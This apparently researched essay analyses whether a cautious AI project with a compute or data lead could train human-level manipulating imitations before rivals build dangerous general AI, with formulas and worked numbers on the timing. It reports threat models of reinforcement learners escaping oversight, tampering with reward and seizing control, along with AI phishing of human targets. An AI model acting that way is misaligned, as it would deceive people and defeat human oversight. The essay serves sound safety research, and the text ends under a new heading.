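# Could one AI project with a lead in compute or data reach human-level manipulation before its rivals build dangerous general AI?

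## The question and where it came from

A human imitation is an AI system trained to act as particular people would in the same situation. Some researchers regard such systems as a safer alternative to AI that pursues goals of its own, and in 2019 one of them, Michael Cohen, asked whether a large number of human imitations could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. This would work only if the imitations came first, so the plan depends on a race. One cautious project, the leader, has a modest advantage in computing power or data and uses it to train a human imitation that can manipulate people as well as a person can. Its less cautious rivals are working towards dangerous general capability, the level at which a system could take control from humanity if it tried. Could the leader reach its goal before its rivals do, and would that be enough?

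### The 2019 proposal

Cohen, now at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the idea in a short post called *Just Imitate Humans?* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. He suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type in response. What they type counts as an action, and whatever they see between actions counts as an observation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. A learning algorithm searches a large set of policies for the one that the record makes most probable. Once the operators are satisfied, they freeze the policy, which then runs quickly because the computer no longer has to keep track of competing hypotheses.

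Cohen proposed imitating a household because its members could take turns at the computer, rest and work together, so the imitation would behave like somebody with a tolerable life. When a commenter pointed out that a copy on a server can't get a hug, Cohen answered that this was why it should imitate a household. Another commenter thought the recording would take an enormous amount of time. Cohen agreed, but said that people could start now and that there were probably many other ways to gather such data. In a later version, he pooled recordings of many households and put a label in front of each one's observations, so that an operator could choose whom to imitate by supplying the label.

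Several readers compared the scheme to uploads, which are scanned human brains running as software. Cohen's system would learn only from outward behaviour. One reader doubted that what it learned would carry over to situations the household had never faced, unless the system also modelled human thinking realistically.

The idea is attractive because a computer could run the trained policy much faster than a person thinks, and in very many copies. Cohen asked whether enough copies could form a singleton, or bring about worldwide coordination and preventive policing, to stop anyone from building an unfriendly AI. Someone would still have to persuade every serious AI lab that running a superhuman system is far too dangerous, which he thought hard but possible.

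The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and Cohen's plan needs this ability. Bostrom also thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, which is roughly the last step of the plan. But he warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there are no neighbours left to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He also saw risks in creating one by force against powerful opponents.

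### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In Cohen's picture, the cautious team uses imitation learning and the careless teams use reinforcement learning. An imitation learner trains on a record of what people did. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not any person would behave that way.

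In board games, imitation and reinforcement learning can produce very different levels of skill. A program that imitates club players at chess will play like a club player, blunders included. Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without learning from human games.

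That freedom also makes reinforcement learning worrying. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would probably recognise an incentive to escape human oversight, interfere with whatever determines its reward, and use force to keep control of it. For imitators, Cohen and Hutter argue the opposite in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (November 2025). They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. This argument is persuasive for a system that imitates well, but critics doubt that training would produce one, because part of the system might come to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter devote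 most of their paper to answering six versions of that worry.

Nobody in 2019 knew which techniques would eventually produce either kind of system, so Cohen reasoned about two mathematical ideals instead.

The ideal imitator applies Solomonoff induction to the household's record. This universal method for predicting sequences, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, takes a weighted average of the predictions of every model that a computer program could express. Cohen and colleagues explain that each model starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter starts with about a thousand times the weight. Models that predict the record well then gain weight relative to the others.

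AIXI is the ideal reinforcement learner. Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind, obtained it by extending Solomonoff's passive prediction to an agent that acts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how AIXI predicts its surroundings using Solomonoff's method, calculates the average reward each course of action would bring, and takes the best. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI more a theory or definition than an algorithm. No real computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method exactly.

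The two suit Cohen's purpose because they predict in the same way, and AIXI also plans towards a reward. One can then ask how much more experience the planner needs before it becomes dangerous, without first guessing what future software will look like.

### From safety to timing

Much of the early discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* was about safety, and Cohen got the impression that readers thought the plan would be easy to carry out. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that using human imitations to prevent dangerous AI requires modeling people very accurately, and that dangerous AI could arrive well before anyone can do that. Many useful tasks don't require a close model of a person, he said, and developers would be tempted to deploy systems that did those tasks well. A system might not need a close model of people to kill them either. Cohen thought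 that taking over the world would require a good understanding of how people reason, and much of the thread is about that disagreement.

In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (August 2019), Dai also wrote that human imitations can be faster and cheaper than humans but not smarter, which puts them at a disadvantage against artificial agents without that limit. The imitations would have to compensate by being faster and more numerous.

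Cohen had listed phishing among the jobs an imitation might do, along with monitoring computers, writing code, making money and managing other imitations. Phishing means posing as a person or organisation someone trusts to get them to hand something over or do something they otherwise wouldn't. As a concrete case, Dai imagined AIXI and an ideal imitator trying to phish the same target. AIXI would model the target directly and could test its approaches on the model. The imitator would model its human trainer, who has only a rough idea of the target, so AIXI ought to do much better.

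Cohen accepted this but said the relevant question was whether one team with some advantage in compute or data could "train ~HSIFAUH to phish well while other teams are still unable to train ~AIXI" well enough to seize control of the world. The tilde means a practical approximation. HSIFAUH, Cohen's abbreviation of "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH", is an imitator that hands a decision back to real people when it is unsure what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) later developed this design formally. The leading team needs only human-level skill at phishing, while a rival with superhuman phishing has not won unless its system can also take over the world.

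Phishing is a sensible test in some respects. People already do it, so a system's performance can be compared with theirs, and it draws on a good model of people in social and strategic situations, which Cohen took to be the bottleneck for both kinds of system. But it is narrower than the human-level manipulation the plan calls for, which means getting people to believe or do things, by argument, deception or pressure, about as well as a skilled person can. A system that could fool a stranger once might still be unable to keep up a false identity for months among colleagues who tell each other what they notice.

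### How the question looks now

Cohen expected to have to record the people an AI would imitate, but AI companies have instead trained imitators on what people had already written. A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, articles, code and conversations. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that both stages typically use the same next-token objective and fit the model to a fixed set of outside data. Both stages are therefore largely imitation. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model on text it generates itself.

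The result may still be quite close to a human imitation. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that predicting a web forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals and personalities. They think later training mostly refines one of the many characters the model has learned to play, the assistant. However, Cohen's design called for happy volunteers who earnestly tried to follow instructions, whereas a language model has learned from novels, quarrels and accounts of fictional AIs. The assistant is also not a particular person whose behaviour anyone could check it against.

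How closely a language model still imitates people depends on how much reinforcement learning is added to it. Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalised for departing from a purely predictive base model. They also prove that when the base is an ideal Bayesian imitator, an advanced agent could earn nearly the maximum reward in unprecedented situations while departing very little from it. This is possible because, in a new situation, the imitator cannot rule out many actions that the person would never take, and the agent can exploit that uncertainty. The theorem concerns an idealised case, and they say that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but it shows that a system built on an imitator is not necessarily an imitator itself.

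Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), dates the era of scaling up next-token prediction to 2018–2023 and describes a massive move to reinforcement learning since. Reinforcement learning is a much less efficient way to learn. Ord estimates that each token of pretraining reveals about 3 bits of information for most of the run, while a reasoning task of more than 10,000 tokens that ends in success or failure reveals at most one bit in all. But progress through imitation tends to slow near the top of the human range, where there are no better examples to copy, while reinforcement learning can go straight past it on the tasks that developers choose.

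Some developers now use more compute for this later training than for the imitation training that precedes it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model for which the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than before, using more compute after pretraining than it took to pretrain the base model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, about when leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but it suggests that a project that avoided it would give up faster progress. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* raises the worry that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make models less like simulated people.

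So the leader and its rivals now begin with the same kind of imitator and differ in how much reinforcement learning they add and what they use it for. If the leader adds a lot, it is building the kind of system it set out to prevent. Most of Cohen's safety argument still applies to a leader that adds none, but that leader gives up a method its rivals rely on.

### What a judge has to settle

Anyone who has to decide whether the plan could work needs a view on each of these:

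- How large is the lead? An advantage in compute or data has to turn into time, and the time has to last while rivals are trying to catch up.
- How hard is a safe and capable human imitation to train, compared with a dangerous reinforcement learner? If the imitation takes far more training, a modest lead won't cover the gap.
- Where are the two finishing lines? The leader needs a test for human-level manipulation that means something outside the laboratory. It also needs some way to tell that a rival is near dangerous general capability, preferably without waiting for a demonstration.
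- Does the system stay within human limits, in its aims as well as its abilities, once it faces situations that none of the people it imitates ever faced?
- How many copies can the leader run at once, and how soon after training ends?
- What could those copies achieve? Dai asked which strategies would get past other people's defences with only human-level skills. Cohen replied with intuitions about how much easier surveillance and rewards would make it to control the copies themselves, which leaves open how the copies would stop anyone else.

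## Setting up the estimate

Several of those questions bear on one quantity, the time between the leader finishing its human imitation and a rival reaching dangerous general capability. This window is negative if the rival finishes first, and a positive window still has to be long enough for the leader to use its imitations. Cohen briefly sketched the reasoning behind such an estimate in his exchange with Dai, and had to correct it when Dai asked him to explain.

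### Cohen's estimate

Cohen counted training in timesteps, where a timestep is one round of observation and action. He supposed that AIXI needs h timesteps to predict human behaviour and d more before it can take over the world, for a total of h + d. Solomonoff induction trained on a record of people also needs h timesteps to predict them. A system that can predict a person can do roughly what that person does, so Cohen put the training needed for human-level phishing at h as well.

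The estimate depends on h being the same for the leader and the rival. If a takeover requires understanding people, as Cohen thought, the rival has to learn everything the leader learns and more.

Cohen at first told Dai that the relevant question was whether d is much smaller than h, which he expected it to be. That is puzzling, because a small d seems to hurt the leader by letting a rival that can predict people take over soon afterwards. Cohen then said he had written too quickly. He had been assuming that the leader itself had to get through h + d timesteps. Perhaps he was comparing that with a rival that becomes dangerous at about h, in which case a modest lead would be enough only if d were small. But the leader can stop at h, and Cohen concluded that any d above zero would be enough.

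To see why, let f be the leader's compute divided by that of its strongest rival. Suppose the rival gets through one unit of training a week, so the leader gets through f units. The leader then needs h/f weeks and the rival needs h + d. Dividing the rival's time by the leader's gives

(h + d) ÷ (h/f) = f × (1 + d/h)

If d were zero, the rival would take exactly f times as long as the leader. Any d above zero makes it longer, so "at least f times as long" holds however small d is. The window is the difference between the two times:

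(h + d) − h/f = d + h × (1 − 1/f)

Suppose h is 100 weeks of training at the rival's pace, d is 10 weeks and f is 1.25. The leader finishes in week 80 and the rival in week 110, which leaves a window of 30 weeks, 10 from the rival's extra task and 20 from the leader's extra computers. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured h or d.

Cohen's correction settles who finishes first, but the length of the window still depends on d. AI companies have all trained models to predict human text, so both sides may already have done much of h. If each has done 80 of the 100 weeks of work, the leader needs 16 more weeks and the rival needs 30, so the window shrinks to 14 weeks. As less shared work remains, the leader's faster computers save it less time, and the window shrinks towards d.

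### When the two systems need different amounts of training

Dai did not accept that both sides face the same h. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, he argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would probably take more compute than human-level AI, and would need much more specific and expensive data.

Neither of them put this disagreement into a formula, but Cohen's reasoning extends to it easily. Let m be the training needed for a safe and capable human imitation and r the training needed for a dangerous reinforcement learner, both in weeks at the rival's pace. Let L be the leader's head start in weeks. Counting from the day the leader begins, it finishes after m/f weeks, while the rival begins in week L and finishes in week L + r. The window, W, is therefore

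W = L + r − m/f

Cohen's version is the special case in which m is h, r is h + d and L is zero. W is positive, and the leader finishes first, only if

f > m/(r + L)

The leader must finish early enough for its imitations to take effect before rivals build dangerous general AI. If this deployment took 20 weeks in Cohen's case, the leader would have 10 weeks to spare. If it took 40, the leader would finish first but still fail unless f were above 1.43. In general, calculating the required f means first subtracting the deployment time from r + L.

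Suppose Dai is right and the imitation is the harder system to train, with m at 150 weeks and r at 60. With f at 1.25 and no head start, the leader finishes in week 120, 60 weeks after the rival builds dangerous general AI, so W is minus 60. To finish first on compute alone, the leader would need f above 2.5, which is more than a modest lead. A head start of half a year would lower this to about 1.74, and with a head start of more than 60 weeks, 1.25 would be enough.

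### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time in each case and leaves the others alone.

| Change | W when m = 100 and r = 110 | W when m = 150 and r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None (f = 1.25, L = 0) | 30 weeks | −60 weeks |
| Double m | −50 | −180 |
| Halve m | 70 | 0 |
| Double r | 140 | 0 |
| Halve r | −25 | −90 |
| Double f, to 2.5 | 70 | 0 |
| Cut f to 1 (no compute lead) | 10 | −90 |
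| Add a 26-week head start | 56 | −34 |

A factor-of-two error in m or r could reverse the result in Cohen's case. Errors that large are quite likely because nobody has built either system, whereas an observer can at least roughly count chips and compare release dates. The leader's entire 25 per cent advantage in compute gives it 20 weeks in Cohen's case and 30 in the other. So the ratio of m to r deserves the most attention, and measuring f carefully can't make up for a bad guess about that ratio.

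Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. When m is 150 and r is 60, doubling f from 1.25 to 2.5 adds 60 weeks to the window, doubling it again to 5 adds 30 more, and doubling it to 10 adds another 15. W can never exceed L + r, however large f becomes, because the leader's extra compute doesn't slow the rival. Each extra week of head start adds a full week to the window, with no upper limit.

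The overall length of the race matters too. If everything in Cohen's case took a tenth as long, the leader would still finish first, but its window would be three weeks. Persuading governments or monitoring laboratories might not go ten times faster.

### What the formula takes for granted

Dividing m by f assumes that a team with a quarter more compute finishes the same training in four-fifths of the time. This can hold even if both teams face steeply diminishing returns, because the better-equipped one still reaches a fixed total of training sooner. It doesn't hold for work that chips don't speed up, such as designing experiments, checking results and deciding whether to go ahead. If such work took 40 of the leader's 100 weeks in Cohen's case, the leader would finish in week 88 instead of week 80, and the window would fall from 30 weeks to 22.

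The formula also holds each team's computing power constant during the race, when in reality it grows quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about fourfold a year in the compute used for pretraining. If both teams' compute grows at that rate, a 25 per cent lead gives the leader much less time, because the rival reaches the leader's present level in about eight weeks. In Cohen's case the window shrinks from 30 weeks to about 18.

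The effect is larger in the harder case. Suppose the rival, with its compute growing at that rate, would need 150 weeks to train the imitation and 60 to train the dangerous agent. Most of the computing in a 150-week programme would happen near the end, so the imitation would take about 13.5 times as much compute as the agent, and f would have to exceed 13.5 instead of 2.5. Anyone who estimates m and r in calendar weeks therefore has to ask how fast compute is assumed to grow.

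The value of f may also change over time. Dai pointed out that the rivals could probably build a profitable agent with less compute than the leader needs for its imitation, as long as the agent did jobs that don't involve modelling people. They could then spend the profits on more computers. Cohen, who had hoped the leader would grow this way, conceded the point.

The estimate also assumes that both sides use equally good methods. Cohen expected them to rely on similar approximations of the two ideals, "whatever those turn out to be", and the imitator to draw on the same advances that make reinforcement learning powerful. If everyone adopted a technique that halved both m and r, the window in Cohen's case would halve to 15 weeks. If only the rival had a technique that halved r, the rival would get there 25 weeks first. With several rivals, r is the least training any of them needs.

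The leader may also have to do work that its rivals skip, which would add to m. When Dai asked about this, Cohen replied that the leader would have extra safety problems to solve only if it had to take special measures against inner optimisers, parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals.

### Why a lead in data is different

Cohen's argument implicitly changes units. His h and d count timesteps, which are amounts of experience. AIXI and Solomonoff induction have unlimited computing power by definition, so experience is the only thing they can run short of. But f is a ratio of compute, so dividing h by f makes sense only if the experience already exists and only has to be processed. For a human imitation, people have to produce that experience at human speed.

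The leader might be able to use its extra chips to learn more from a small record. Kim and colleagues tested this approach by training language models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, learning details of the training text that did not carry over to new text, and their predictions got worse. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, fixed this. Predictions then improved steadily with model size, though towards a limit. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models raised that limit. Kim and colleagues estimated that their best recipe, with infinite compute, would match the usual one trained on 5.17 times as much text. The best set of models they actually trained matched the usual recipe with 3.75 times as much text.

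On these figures, a leader with a fifth of the recordings it would otherwise need might make up the rest with more chips, but a leader with a fiftieth could not. How far chips can replace recordings is uncertain, because the experiments were small and the prediction that the gain will persist with more text is an extrapolation. The gain was larger when the researchers adapted an existing model to mathematics. Training several models repeatedly on 4 billion tokens and averaging their outputs beat ordinary training on 73 billion. A team that built its imitation by adapting a language model would be closer to this second case, although learning how a particular person behaves may not be much like learning mathematics.

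A shortage of data can also hurt bigger models more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size. In the law they fitted, the removable part of a large enough model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the amount of text. Doubling the text therefore removes about 8 per cent of that error, and adding a quarter more removes less than 3 per cent. If the same holds for recordings of people, a modest lead in data would make the imitation only slightly more accurate.

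The leader finishes only when it has both done the computing and gathered the recordings, so m/f in the formula should be replaced by whichever of the two times is longer. Suppose that in Cohen's case gathering the recordings takes 80 weeks, the same as the computing. Doubling the leader's compute would then leave the window at 30 weeks instead of raising it to 70. The leader could recruit more volunteers, but this would help less with conduct that unfolds over months than with short tasks, because a thousand people recorded for a week don't show what one person does over a year. An imitation that defers to real people when it is unsure also needs those people to be available while it learns.

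Recordings that the leader already holds are therefore more like a head start than a compute lead, because they save weeks of waiting that a rival can't avoid by buying chips. But the rival might steal the recordings, or might not need them.

Meta recently tried to gather such data from its own staff. In April, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. Two months later, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was pausing the programme after it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that workers had protested against it. Meta's ample supply of computers could not keep the recordings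 coming once employees objected.

Existing recordings may get around the problem for some skills. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a system that Standard Intelligence trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. A second model inferred the users' actions from changes on the screen, so nobody had to log each keystroke. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company says its early results moved computer use from being limited by data to being limited by compute. Recording 11 million new hours in 80 weeks would take about 3,400 people working 40 hours a week, which is expensive but possible. However, the demonstrations involve websites, engineering drawings and driving a car, so they don't show whether screen recordings contain enough information about how people win and abuse trust.

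Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it, because software progress allows the same capabilities to be reached with less compute and data. AI systems can also try some real tasks, check the results and improve. This could reduce the number of recordings the leader needs. But trial and error suits a reinforcement learner better than an imitator, because a system's own attempts don't show what a particular person would have done.

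A general increase in computing power could therefore hurt the leader even if its relative advantage stayed the same. If both teams in Cohen's case doubled their computing power at the start, the rival would finish in 55 weeks instead of 110, but the leader would still be waiting for recordings until week 80, and W would be minus 25. If the recordings had already existed, the leader would have finished in week 40, 15 weeks before the rival.

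## Judging whether people are harder to model than the rest of the world

The ratio of m to r depends largely on how much information about people each system needs. Cohen and Dai argued about this in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* and never settled it.

Cohen thought a reinforcement learner and a system that imitates a household had to learn much the same things. The reinforcement learner has to model people because they are part of the world, and the imitator has to learn a good deal about the world because people act on what they believe about it. He said the two tasks were, on the face of it, about equally difficult in the data and intelligence they required, but Dai expected imitation to be much harder.

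### The size of the target

Dai thought of training as a search through possible programs. Far more programs would count as human-level AI than as a human imitation accurate enough to be safe. Developers would have to use a crude search method, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. With enough computing power, this search might find a program that learns far more efficiently than the search itself does. If that program were a general agent, it could work out how people behave. Dai argued that to produce an imitation, the crude search would have to fit human behavior directly, which would take more computing and a lot of expensive data about people.

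Cohen replied that this compared an agent that hadn't yet learned about the world with a predictor that had already learned about people. Crude search could just as well find an efficient general-purpose predictor, which could then learn about people from a modest record. A general predictor should be at least as easy to find as a general agent, because an agent also needs to predict.

The history of language models supports part of Cohen's reply. Pretraining is a slow search through an enormous amount of text, but the resulting model can learn a fair amount about one person from a few pages. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript in its prompt and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.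 The model gave the person's own answer 69.4 per cent of the time, and 67.1 per cent of the time when they deleted 80 per cent of each transcript.

This kind of data is also cheap. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. But an interview records what people say about themselves. To imitate how people build and exploit trust, a leading project would need to record them doing it, and Dai's point about cost is much stronger for that kind of data.

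### How much detail each system needs

Dai also argued that an agent can model people in only as much detail as its task requires, whereas an imitator has to model them fully whatever the task. Cohen accepted this for some tasks, such as chess, which requires no model of people, and driving, which requires only a rough one. But he thought the main hurdle left for self-driving cars was people's behaviour in relatively rare situations.

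He argued, though, that an imitator only has to model its people in the situations they actually meet. If an operator shows the household a video and asks whether anything looks suspicious, the imitator doesn't have to work out what the same people would do if someone put them in charge of espionage. A planner also has to consider situations that never arise, because it chooses between actions by predicting how people would respond to each.

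Cohen is probably right that a planner has to consider more situations, but it can dismiss most of its options with a rough guess and favour plans in which people's reactions hardly matter. The leading project also wants its imitations to watch over laboratories, write code, earn money and win people's trust, and the more jobs it gives them, the more situations they actually face.

Even within a single situation, an imitator might concentrate on the wrong details, such as a person's characteristic errors or how a picture affects their decision by bringing back a memory. Dai asked how a predictor could focus on the person's values and strategic reasoning instead. An agent, by contrast, would learn which details helped it reach its goal. Cohen thought the problem would be small, because what a person does next depends mostly on the task and on some sensible human way of doing it. A good imitation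 would get those right, and its remaining errors would mostly concern quirks that it could safely get wrong.

This may be true of ordinary work, but prediction training gives little weight to rare decisions. Suppose one recorded action in 100,000 is a decision about whether to betray a colleague, and the imitator gives only a 1 per cent chance to what the person really does. That mistake adds about 6.6 bits of error when it happens, but less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average error per action. Training would hardly correct it, even though that decision might be the one that matters most to the leader.

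Cohen and Dai disagreed about whether an AI would need a good model of people to take over. Cohen thought it would have to anticipate how people would respond to a given approach and know how to get around their suspicions. A safe imitation and a dangerous agent would therefore both have to model what he called "the smart part of the human", and he suggested that this might be the crux of the disagreement. Dai granted that both would need this model, for the sake of argument, but argued that the imitation would also have to model human values accurately, while the agent would only have to know that people's values differ from its own and that they would probably resist. Cohen didn't think moderate errors about values would make an imitation dangerous.

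Cohen's position is harder to defend here because r is the training needed for the easiest route to a takeover. His argument works only if every route requires a good understanding of people, so a single exception would be enough for Dai. A takeover through persuasion and office politics would certainly require that understanding. An attack that relied mainly on technical skill might not, although the attacker would still have to avoid discovery while preparing.

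Dai's evidence came from multiplayer video games, where reinforcement learners tended to reach human level before anyone could build imitations of human players that were as good. Cohen attributed this to self-play. A program that trains against copies of itself can assume that its opponents play roughly as it does, so it needs little extra learning to model them. It would lose that advantage against people. He added that people's behaviour in a game is a tiny part of the behaviour that someone trying to take over the world would need to understand. These are good reasons not to generalise from games. But an agent built on a language model gets a rough model of people from human text before its reinforcement learning starts, which is probably more useful than self-play for dealing with people.

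Cohen also pointed out that planning takes time. Even if modelling the world is about as hard as modelling a household, the agent has to plan as well. Planning against an opponent who responds is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. He acknowledged that rules of thumb work well and that a plan needn't be optimal. Planning probably adds something to r, because a reinforcement learner has to choose actions many times during training, but the worst case is little help in estimating how much.

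### The phishing comparison worked through

In Dai's phishing example, the imitator has a perfect model of its trainer and the agent has a perfect model of the target. Suppose there are ten ways to approach the target, only one of which would work, and the trainer would pick the right one three times in ten. The imitator also succeeds three times in ten, and more training can't improve on that because it only teaches the imitator to match the trainer. The agent can try all ten approaches on its model of the target and use the one that works, so it succeeds every time.

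Some evidence suggests that a trained model can reproduce one person's rough understanding of another. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name on people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in four economic games, and they were better at predicting people. When Centaur took the participants' place, it was also better at predicting people, with 64 per cent of its predictions right for human players and 35 per cent for the artificial one.

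However, assuming perfect models leaves out the difficulty of building them. The leader can record the trainer, who is a volunteer, for months, but the target may have left very little data. The agent then has to rely on what it knows about people in general, much as the trainer does. Its advantage should be greatest against someone with a long public record and much smaller against a private person.

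Dai mentioned a further handicap for the imitator. It may run so much faster than its trainers that they can't read everything it has seen, so it would learn from them how to act with gaps in its memory. That would matter little in one short exchange, but forgetting an earlier lie could ruin a deception lasting months.

To narrow the gap, he suggested letting the imitations test possible actions on a separate predictor trained on other things. Cohen agreed that the household could have another computer. This would probably help, but the leader would then have to train something like the agent's model of the world as well as the imitation, so m would rise. The combined system could also do things that nobody in the household could do alone.

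### Predicting a person and being one

Predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which may be practically impossible. A person can effortlessly make up a nonsense word, but predicting which one would take a very detailed model of that person. Some text also took its author hours to write, while a language model has only a fixed number of processing steps to predict each word.

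If the leader had to keep training until its system predicted people as well as possible, m would be enormous. But a human imitation can fall well short of that. Let p be the probabilities of a person's next action given everything the system has observed, and let q be the probabilities the system assigns. Its average prediction error is then

H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the part of the average error that even the best prediction can't remove. D(p‖q) is the extra error from having the wrong probabilities, and it is zero when q equals p. Suppose somebody picks a nonsense word from a thousand that are equally likely. The best predictor gives each word a probability of one in a thousand and has an average error of about 10 bits. A system that draws at random from the same thousand words behaves exactly like the person, even though it can't predict which word the person will say next.

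The argument is stronger when the record contains clues that a cleverer predictor could use. Somebody's old messages might make one nonsense word far likelier than the rest. A system that missed this would assign the wrong probabilities, though it might still pass for the person in almost any conversation. In the primes example, a system with some working memory could choose two primes and then multiply them, as a person would, without factoring anything.

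A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that predicting text well enough to function as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting it almost perfectly. Yudkowsky's argument does show that prediction training keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human ability, so there is no reason to expect improvement to stop at that level. It also strengthens Dai's worry about wasted effort, since some of that improvement would go into predicting things that are no use to the leader.

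### Byrnes's view of where the danger comes from

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that learns as brains do, thinks dangerous AI won't come from imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) says only two explanations work in practice for how an AI could accomplish something impressive. It may do what a skilled human would do in the same situation, or it may search for actions that bring about a particular result. He calls the second consequentialism and attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to the first. He expects superintelligence to need the full power of consequentialism, whether developers add it to language models or, as he thinks more likely, invent a different kind of AI.

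*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation during pretraining. Before training, a model might have one chance in 10<sup>50</sup> of correctly answering a difficult mathematical problem. Pretraining raises this to one in a thousand, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback to one in a hundred, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which training improves the model's chances.

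The same figures are little reassurance for the leader, because the last, roughly 300-fold increase turns a system that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time, and a rival that already has a pretrained model only has to supply that increase. Byrnes says his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers scale up this kind of reinforcement learning enough, and Cursor and others have since scaled it up a great deal.

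If Byrnes is right that dangerous AI will be of a new kind, Cohen's estimate can no longer assume a shared h. The new system would learn about people the same way it learns about everything else around it, and it would not need to train on human text as a language model does. The rival's progress would then depend on an invention whose date nobody can estimate from present training runs. The leader might have many years, or very little time once the invention came.

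Byrnes also doubts that imitation can capture how people learn. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page she couldn't follow in the first week makes sense by the fourth. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again for every word it writes, in a limited number of steps.

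Commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, which gives it far more steps to work with. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that it can easily use. Others objected to the general claim because people learn, so a system that couldn't learn would imitate a person badly. Byrnes answers that no realistic amount of imitation training would produce a good imitation.

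This matters more to the leader the longer its imitations have to work without retraining. They need little beyond what they learned in training to deceive someone in a single conversation, but working inside an organisation for a year would require them to learn its habits, its disputes and who trusts whom. If notes aren't enough for that, the leader will need another way to update the system, and will then have to show that the updated system is still a human imitation.

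### What developers built first

Developers trained language models on human text before they made them into strong agents, which is roughly the order in Cohen's estimate. This counts against the idea that strong general agents would arrive before anyone had a useful model of people.

But predicting text from a huge and varied collection of writers gave the developers a good enough starting point, which is much closer to what Dai expected. They never had to imitate anybody accurately before moving on. The shared training is therefore only part of what the leader needs, because it still has to turn the pretrained model into an accurate imitation, while the rival has to turn it into a dangerous agent.

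Suppose the accurate imitation needs a further a weeks of training at the rival's pace and the dangerous agent needs b. If both start from the same model on the same day, the leader finishes first only if

a < f × b

With f at 1.25, the leader can do at most a quarter more additional training than its rival, even if deployment takes no time. In Cohen's own case, the leader is finished once it can predict people well, so a would be zero. How far a is above zero depends on how well a language model already predicts people and what it takes to improve its predictions.

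### How well models predict people's choices

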